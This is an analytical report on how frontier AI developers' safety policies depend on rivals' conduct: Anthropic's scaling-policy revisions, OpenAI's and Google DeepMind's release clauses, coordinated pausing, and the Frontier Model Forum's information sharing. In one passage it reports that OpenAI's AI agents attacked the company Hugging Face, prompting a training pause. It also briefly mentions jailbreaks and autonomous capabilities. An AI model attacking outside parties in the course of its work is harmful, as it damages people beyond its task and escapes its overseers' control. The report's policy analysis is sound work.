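| Automate or greatly speed up research, including AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and assess models for harmful goals | Make a strong argument that covers hostile states, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

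SL4 is the second-highest security level on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. According to Williams and Freund, it would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard in the first and third rows of the table. It doesn't state that expectation for the second and fourth rows, where the danger is greatest and precautions cost the most.

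In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more openness about its plans and risks. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it publicly grades itself. The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken one just because it is failing to meet it. It has met at least one ambitious goal, which was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

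Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If that explanation depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. These rules don't require Anthropic to pause, and Mowshowitz objected in a follow-up post that the policy sets no condition a model must meet before release.

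Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into a single year. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted report and can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

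Anthropic invited reviews before it had to, and they were critical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This is a criticism of the argument, and METR could have made it while agreeing that the risk was low. It suggests that reviewers can speak freely, although they have no power to delay a model.

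### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's competitor clause, a passage that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The clause covers three situations, and Anthropic promises to delay in only two of them.

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** The company has developed a highly capable model or will do so imminently, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

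2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** The company has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of safety, as far as it can judge it, and will delay until it does.

3. **A competitor has a better safeguard.** The company has strong evidence that a rival's precaution is significantly better than its own and that it could match it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

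Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when danger is greatest in the models of an AI race. The first situation in Appendix A resembles a comfortable lead in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader gives up little by promising to be careful. The second resembles an assurance game in which everyone else has already acted.

Pausing also eventually ends the promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead, because the company loses about a month of its lead for every month it waits. If it stops when it is six months ahead, the promise lapses within six months, and sooner if a lead of two or three months no longer counts as significant.

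The second promise applies only if every relevant rival has strong safety measures, so it does not bind Anthropic if even one of them is careless. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could be careless without breaking it. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, so its promises were conditional in principle. But Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals lacked equivalent ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if its rivals do or it has a clear lead. Evidence about competitors is usually poor, so a company is likely to keep the safeguards it started with.

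### The threshold after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, added a sentence to Appendix A clarifying that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. The addition created no new duty. Later in April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

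Both promises to delay depend on whether a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, gives two ways the company can reach that threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. If capabilities would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' gains into one, an 81-fold improvement. For this second route, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

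Anthropic excluded the case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it equally. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". By autumn, the estimated acceleration was very close to the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in its August Risk Report, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

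On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably fell short. The filing didn't identify those future models or give dates for them, and Anthropic was still working out the implications of the finding. To trigger the first promise in Appendix A, it would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

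Such evidence is scarce partly because developers hide it from each other. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is understandable, but a rival with a clause like Appendix A would need such information about Anthropic to know whether its own promise applied.

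### Why Anthropic said it couldn't stop alone

Anthropic based its case for the change on the total risk from all AI models. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence competitors and governments. A pause could therefore increase the total risk even if it reduced the risk from Anthropic's own models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) cites an Anthropic executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

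The company also said that its original plan had partly failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would alert the world, but the tests gave unclear results. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This evidence was too weak to persuade rivals or a US government that had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

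Anthropic's argument is strongest if rivals would have carried on at full speed while it paused. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a convincing commitment leads rivals to slow down too. Nobody knows how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have reacted, because Anthropic never paused.

The argument also requires the developer that pauses to be more careful than those that don't. This may be true of Anthropic, but any developer can believe it about itself. If four companies each think the other three are less responsible, all four will conclude that pausing would be a mistake.

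### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics objected more to how Anthropic had presented the old policy than to the new one. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. When a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it.

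In a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the earlier policy would bind them even if they later wanted to back out. He thought a pause ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders considered it a good idea, since they could rewrite the policy if they didn't. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from this trust and that breaking the promise will make future cooperation between developers harder.

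Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped invent this type of policy with METR in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. But he said that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it. His 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment had suggested that early promises could include an escape clause for when a careless rival was close to building something more capable.

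Hubinger gave a similar defence. He said his earlier comment had described where the lines were, and that he hadn't claimed Anthropic would never move them. He also said people should now have less confidence in such policies, because the policies depended on regulation that had become very unlikely.

These replies show that the plan always relied on governments, but they don't fully answer the complaint. A company can hope for regulation and still promise to pause until it arrives, which is how Hubinger's original comment reads. Habryka said the employees he spoke to had never told him the promise depended on other companies adopting the same policy. At most, they had said Anthropic would revise it as it learned more.

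Anthropic's other main defence is that the higher levels might have required something no company can achieve alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach, and version 3.0 also moved SL4 from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations. Anthropic has to defend that change on grounds of cost and competition.

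There was more agreement about whether the change was right. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held to account. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a quiet breach later. Williams and Freund were somewhat negative at first but came to a similar view. They argued that under the old rule Anthropic would have had to fall behind or use its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. A company also has a reason to deny crossing a threshold when the rule heavily penalizes it for doing so.

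### A promise its author could rewrite

Anthropic's board could change the policy, and Anthropic faced no fine or lost contract for withdrawing its promise, only a loss of trust. The prospect of losing trust was enough to support ASL-3, which Anthropic could afford. Abandoning the promise became more tempting as its models approached thresholds where the safeguards would be much more expensive, because the penalty for withdrawing did not increase with the expense.

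Because Anthropic changed the rule first, nobody learned whether the company would have obeyed it at great sacrifice. A pause would have been a costly signal, an act that shows intent because someone without that intent wouldn't make the sacrifice. Williams and Freund think a pause could have pushed others to address the collective-action problem, and that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had competitor clauses.

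Williams and Freund suggest unconditional promises that Anthropic could still keep, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. These would burden the company far less than an open-ended pause, so competition would put less pressure on it to drop them.

Anthropic can still hold back without having promised to. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. But competitors couldn't have planned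 around a decision that Anthropic was free not to make, and they can't be sure how long the pause will last.

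## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses in their safety frameworks that make their precautions depend on what rivals do, and Meta includes a similar comparison in its definition of danger. These passages mostly work as release clauses, which let a developer weaken or skip a safeguard if a rival lacks it. A matching promise instead commits a developer to a precaution if its rivals take it too.

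### How the two conditions change the game

In the first four-developer game, a precaution costs the developer that takes it 10 and brings each of the four developers 4, so a developer always saves 6 by abstaining. Suppose three developers have publicly promised to act, and each would lose 7 in trust by breaking the promise. They will keep acting even if the fourth, which promised nothing, abstains. The three then get 2 each and the fourth gets 12.

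Suppose a release clause lets the three stop without losing any trust once the fourth abstains. The first to stop raises its own payoff from 2 to 8 and lowers the payoff of each of the other two to −2. They then stop as well, and everybody ends up with 0. Each of the three gains 6 from its own decision and loses 8 from the decisions of the other two.

A release clause could also work as a threat. If the fourth developer knows that the others will stop as soon as it abstains, it will get 0 by abstaining and 6 by acting, so it should act. But the threat would work only if the others responded quickly and predictably, and it wouldn't deter a rival that cares little about the risk.

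A matching promise that binds all four developers raises each one's payoff from 0 to 6, but a single holdout can block it. If the promise could instead take effect with three developers, those three would get 2 each, which is still better than 0. The holdout would get 12, however, so each developer would prefer to be the holdout. If only two acted, each of them would lose 2.

If developers knew everything about each other, the two conditions would have almost the same effect, since each developer would take the precaution when everyone else did. In practice, they know little about each other's safeguards. When a developer can't tell what a rival is doing, a release clause leaves its safeguard in place, while a matching promise doesn't take effect. The result therefore depends heavily on who decides whether the condition has been met, what evidence they need, and what happens if they are wrong.

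### OpenAI's clause

When OpenAI announced a new version of its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter than that line suggests. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, which could create new kinds of severe risk, it also requires safeguards during development. If a rival develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability, on these conditions:

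- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition, that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer, limits how far standards can fall. Two developers can't each be more protective than the other, so if both followed this rule, they couldn't keep undercutting each other. But if a competitor has no safeguards at all, almost any safeguards would be more protective, so OpenAI could weaken its own a lot and still meet the condition.

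OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Public acknowledgement would at least give outsiders something to challenge. But the clause sets no penalty for a mistaken judgement and doesn't require OpenAI to restore a safeguard if the rival later adopts one.

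OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The four conditions don't apply to this ordinary assessment. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI more willing to release a model, even if OpenAI announced no change in its requirements. This is probably a bigger weakness than the clause itself, because outsiders would find it harder to notice.

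The required level of safety is also vague. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the new version better than the old one but objected that its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance. A company has less need for permission to lower a standard that already leaves it so much discretion.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its passage on accepting risk refers to risk tiers and safety margins but doesn't mention competitors' conduct. Relaxing a safeguard under OpenAI's voluntary framework therefore wouldn't automatically make the remaining risk acceptable under the legal one.

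The Preparedness Framework became much more demanding in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

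OpenAI based that judgement on its own protections. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, and OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't argue that a rival's weaker safeguards made its own less necessary. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI also didn't identify a rival model that would have met the clause's conditions, so it may have had little opportunity to use the clause.

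OpenAI may change or drop the clause. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework after finding that Astra might have reached that level.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good. It adds that some of the company's precautions would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Google DeepMind published this version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026 and still listed it as the newest in July.

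Google DeepMind's permission to do less comes from its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, not from that statement alone. Before releasing a model that has reached a danger threshold for misuse, the company considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations". It may also accept less security against theft than it normally recommends, for instance if its protections match those on other models with similar capabilities.

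These rules are looser than OpenAI's clause. They don't require Google DeepMind to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival, and the passage doesn't require it to announce that a rival's conduct affected its decision. If every developer could justify its security by matching the others, they could all stay at the existing standard, however low.

Google DeepMind also assesses the evidence internally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, described the update as an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If the company wrongly decided that a rival's model was equally dangerous, it could release its own with too little protection, and the public might learn of the mistake only after someone had misused the model.

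When a model reaches a threshold for automating AI research, Google DeepMind judges its deployment safeguards by considerations such as how well they work and how the model tends to behave, rather than by the comparison with other public models that it uses for some other dangers. It still allows comparisons with other developers' security.

### Thresholds that move with the competition

Meta takes rivals into account earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to require special treatment. METR quotes Meta's policy, which sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta says it will stop development. But on a natural reading, a model doesn't uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already makes possible. In that case, the policy wouldn't require extra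 safeguards, and Meta would have no exception to announce.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem by using fixed baselines in their thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI compares what a beginner could do with the model against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with what would be expected without generative AI.

The choice of baseline matters because danger can build up in small steps. Suppose a beginner has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon without AI, and each of ten successive models raises that chance by 2 percentage points, so that it reaches 21 percent with the tenth. A developer that compares each model with the previous one finds an increase of 2 points every time and never reaches a 10-point threshold. A developer that compares the tenth model with having no AI finds an increase of 20 points.

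The thresholds that METR quotes from Microsoft and Amazon depend on what a model can do and don't mention other developers' models. Competition can still affect later decisions under such a threshold, because a company may compare its model with others when it judges the remaining risk, as Google DeepMind's framework illustrates. METR also finds that Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Their policies therefore contain no promise to stop developing a dangerous model, with or without an exception for what competitors do.

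### When the same danger is available elsewhere

Defenders of release clauses argue that a safeguard may achieve very little once a rival offers the same capability without it, because someone planning a cyberattack can use the most permissive model. The careful developer then bears the cost of the safeguard alone but hardly reduces the risk.

This argument works well for precautions that are effective only if everyone takes them, as in the assurance game. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from misuse is 5 percent if one unprotected model is available and 5.25 percent if two are, because most attackers need only one. Protecting one of the two models then reduces the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

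The argument is much weaker for models that might cause harm on their own. If two uncontrolled models each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent. Making one safe lowers that to 5 percent, which reduces the risk by almost as much as if the other model didn't exist. Google DeepMind is therefore right not to consider other public models in its deployment rules for AI research capabilities, where a model's own behaviour is a large part of the concern.

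Even for misuse, the argument can lead to a bad result when each developer cites the other's unprotected model. In the example with a 5.25 percent risk, each of the two developers can truthfully say that protecting its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.25 points. If both act on that reasoning, both models stay unprotected. Yet protecting both would remove the entire 5.25 points, about ten times the sum of the two separate reductions, so the developers' individual calculations leave out most of the risk.

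OpenAI's policy requires it to remain more protective than its rival. If both developers followed that rule, they could not each justify the same weak safeguards by pointing to the other's. Google DeepMind's rules have no equivalent requirement. A better release clause would let a developer relax a safeguard while its rival lacked one, but require the developer to restore it if the rival agreed to adopt one too.

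The defence also depends on the models being close substitutes. An attacker may still prefer the safer company's model if it is more capable, cheaper or easier to use. The rival may also fix its safeguards soon, although it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability can't cite anyone else's model. Its decision matters especially because releasing the model without adequate protection would give every later developer an excuse to do the same.

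### Promises to help or to pause together

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader needs this promise from the second team, which is tempted to break it once the leader has slowed down. OpenAI's promise carried no stated penalty for breaking it, so a leader would have had to trust OpenAI to keep it.

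OpenAI would also have had to judge whether a rival was close to success and whether it was safety-conscious. Developers hide much of the evidence of their progress, and there is no agreed test for whether a project is safety-conscious. If OpenAI judged a rival too generously, it could help a reckless project win. If it was too suspicious, it would keep racing against a project it had promised to help, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had broken its promise.

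Alaga and Schuett made a more precise proposal in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any that failed. Other developers would then learn of the result and pause work on similar models. Work would resume only after the danger had been analysed, safeguards were in place and the models met a safety threshold.

Developers would pause training and deployment, restrict access to similar models they had already released, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't open-source their frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public.

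The scheme could improve the incentive to test honestly. Suppose pausing is the precaution in the four-developer game. If a failed test obliges only the tester to pause, the tester gets −6 and has a reason not to test too thoroughly. If the same result makes all four pause, the tester gets 6. This works only if the others comply, and a developer too far behind to have a "similar" model could keep training and catch up.

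Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who decides whether to pause. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could instead agree collectively to pause, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and pause whenever one failed. In the strongest version, the law would require tests and pauses. An auditor has an advantage over a competitor as a judge because it doesn't gain market share by calling a developer's model dangerous. A standard clause in its contracts could also let it notify the other developers when a model fails.

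By default, compliance would depend on goodwill. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. Developers that made legally binding promises could face liability for breaking them. According to Lawfare, the antitrust risks of the versions also vary with the level of commitment they require.

The proposal does not specify how badly a model must do to fail or how similar another model must be for its developer to pause, which are its two most important definitions. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. A false alarm could stop work across the industry. They suggest that developers plan other uses for idle chips and avoid promising release dates, which would make false alarms less expensive.

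In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but people who agree on it may still disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous. The same survey found little support for letting one company scrutinise another's work.

Executives' statements in 2026 were much less specific. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' involvement. This explains why a company might refuse to act alone, but it doesn't commit the company to anything if regulators do get involved. Anthropic went further in June, saying it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. The wider endorsements followed in September.

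Even Anthropic's statement let the company decide which developers counted and what verification was good enough. It also didn't specify how much Anthropic would slow down, or for how long. If its rivals slowed down and Anthropic wrongly concluded that they hadn't, it could keep going without breaking any clear promise, and the rivals would then have a reason to speed up again.

OpenAI showed in August that one company can slow down briefly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for models the company intended to deploy, after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that type on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It didn't make these steps conditional on what its rivals did. But a company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks to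 fix security problems than by slowing down indefinitely while competitors continue, which the other executives said a company couldn't do alone.

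## The Frontier Model Forum as an industry body

A developer whose promise depends on what its rivals do needs to know what they are doing. The largest American developers could exchange that information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has made some safety work cheaper and given its members a private channel for warnings, but its published rules contain no penalty for a member that neglects its precautions.

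### Members and rules

Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, runs the Forum. He named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, and the news items on the Forum's *Publications* page include no later arrivals. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose absence Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* noted when the Forum began, is still not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. A member that slowed down would therefore have to worry about competitors outside the Forum.

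The capability requirement probably isn't what keeps xAI out of the Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer can be some way behind the leaders and still meet that standard.

The Forum's *Membership* page lists the other requirements. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and publish its guidelines for managing them. It must show that its safety reviews could lead it to delay or suspend a release, though none of these requirements obliges it to ever delay one. It must also show that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations, and promise to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

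The Forum has the tax status of a trade association under American law, although it has a policy against lobbying. Its income comes from members' fees. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when it averaged $500,000 per member.

Each member has a seat on the board that oversees the Forum. Most of the six representatives listed in the annual report work on policy or public affairs, and none is a chief executive. The founders wrote in the Forum's *Our purpose* that they also planned an advisory board with a wider range of backgrounds. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (October 2023) reported that the advisory board would follow within months. The Forum's later accounts of its governance mention only the members' own board, so any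 rule that burdened the members would need their consent.

### A private channel for warnings

In March 2025, 20 months after the founding, all six members signed an agreement to share information about risks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- **Flaws** that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and attacks that corrupt its training data.
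- **Threats**, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, including testing models, improving safeguards and detecting attackers. The restriction matters because a developer that describes a weakness in its model doesn't want to help a rival build a better product.

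The Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that by February 2026 its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the information-sharing channel to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

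These are plausible benefits. If one developer finds a jailbreak that works on several models, the other five can fix it without repeating the search. But the Forum didn't report how many items the members exchanged, who contributed them, or what any company changed as a result. One or two members could be supplying most of the warnings while the rest free-ride.

The third category could matter most for an agreement to slow down, because hidden progress makes cheating more tempting. A member could use the channel to tell its rivals that an unreleased model had become dangerous. However, each member decides what to disclose, and the nine permitted uses don't include checking whether another member follows its own safety framework. OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses both call for evidence about rivals' conduct, but the Forum hasn't set up a way to collect it.

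### Common methods and a small research fund

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. They cover subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, protecting models and using outside assessors. A developer writing its first safety framework can save months of work by starting from them.

Common methods can also make developers easier to compare. In May 2025 the Forum described an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. If developers use the same threshold, outsiders can more easily notice when one of them changes its own. But because the threshold marks only where a model may need these measures, each company still decides how to respond. Another brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish,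 those to show only to trusted experts and those to keep private. Some secrecy is justified because detailed results could help an attacker, but it leaves the companies being compared in control of most of the evidence.

The $12 million AI Safety Fund supports outside researchers. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with charitable donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over.

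One grant helped the research group SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of which use original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams can use the test to check whether a model gives troubleshooting advice that would otherwise have to come from an expert. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, developed about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial weapons.

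The $12 million fund is tiny beside its backers' AI businesses. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in April that OpenAI alone had completed a $122 billion fundraise, about 10,000 times the size of the fund. It put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $25 billion a year, or about $12 million every four hours. The comparison shows how little the companies have committed to jointly funded research, especially since donors provided part of the fund. It doesn't measure how much the companies spend on safety, because they do most of that work themselves.

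### Cooperation against copying

The members found it easier to cooperate when their own revenue was at stake. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models. The technique, distillation, trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms.

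The Forum's February brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), had given a safety reason for opposing such copying. A student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so it might help a criminal with a cyberattack when the original would have refused. In June, Meserole warned Congress that the danger grows when the copier releases the model openly, because anyone can then use it. This concern is serious, but the Forum's definition of authorised distillation includes copying an open model under a permissive licence, and the resulting student could also lack safeguards. The Forum's distinction therefore depends on the developer's permission as well as the danger to the public.

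The commercial reason was at least as strong. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free to run. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the companies as protecting their commercial edge.

Unlike in the first four-developer game, a developer that acts alone here can come out ahead. Suppose that preparing a report on a suspicious group of accounts costs a developer 1 unit and saves each of the four developers 4, since a cheap copy of any of their models would take customers from all of them. The developer that shares the report gains 3 even if nobody else ever shares, so it doesn't need to trust its rivals or be able to punish them. Sharing also slows competitors outside the Forum, whereas a pause would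 slow its members. The companies' success against copying is therefore weak evidence that they could sustain a joint pause.

### What a member loses by abstaining

The Forum's activities can change a developer's incentives by making a precaution cheaper, letting others see whether the developer takes it, or imposing a loss if it doesn't.

| Activity | Makes precaution cheaper? | Makes conduct visible? | Penalises abstaining? |
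|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaws and threats | Yes | Slightly, to other members | No |
| Sharing dangerous capabilities | Yes | To other members, if the developer chooses | No |
| Technical reports and thresholds | Yes | Partly, by making frameworks comparable | No |
| AI Safety Fund | Yes | Partly, through tests that outsiders can run | No |
| Membership requirements | No | Partly, through published guidelines | Only by refusing entry |
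| Sharing on model copying | Slightly, by protecting safeguards | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria, governance account and annual report contain no provisions for auditing members' conduct, fining them or expelling them. The founders also promised a charter, which could contain such rules. The Forum hasn't announced any sanctions.

The Frontier Model Forum could penalize members without collecting fines. Only members receive the shared warnings, so the Forum could make access depend on an outside inspection of each member's safeguards. Losing the information on copying would do a developer some commercial harm. But a developer cut off from warnings about jailbreaks would become easier to attack, which could harm the public too. Antitrust law may also limit how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

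### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties on a much larger scale. Its trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), all of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result.

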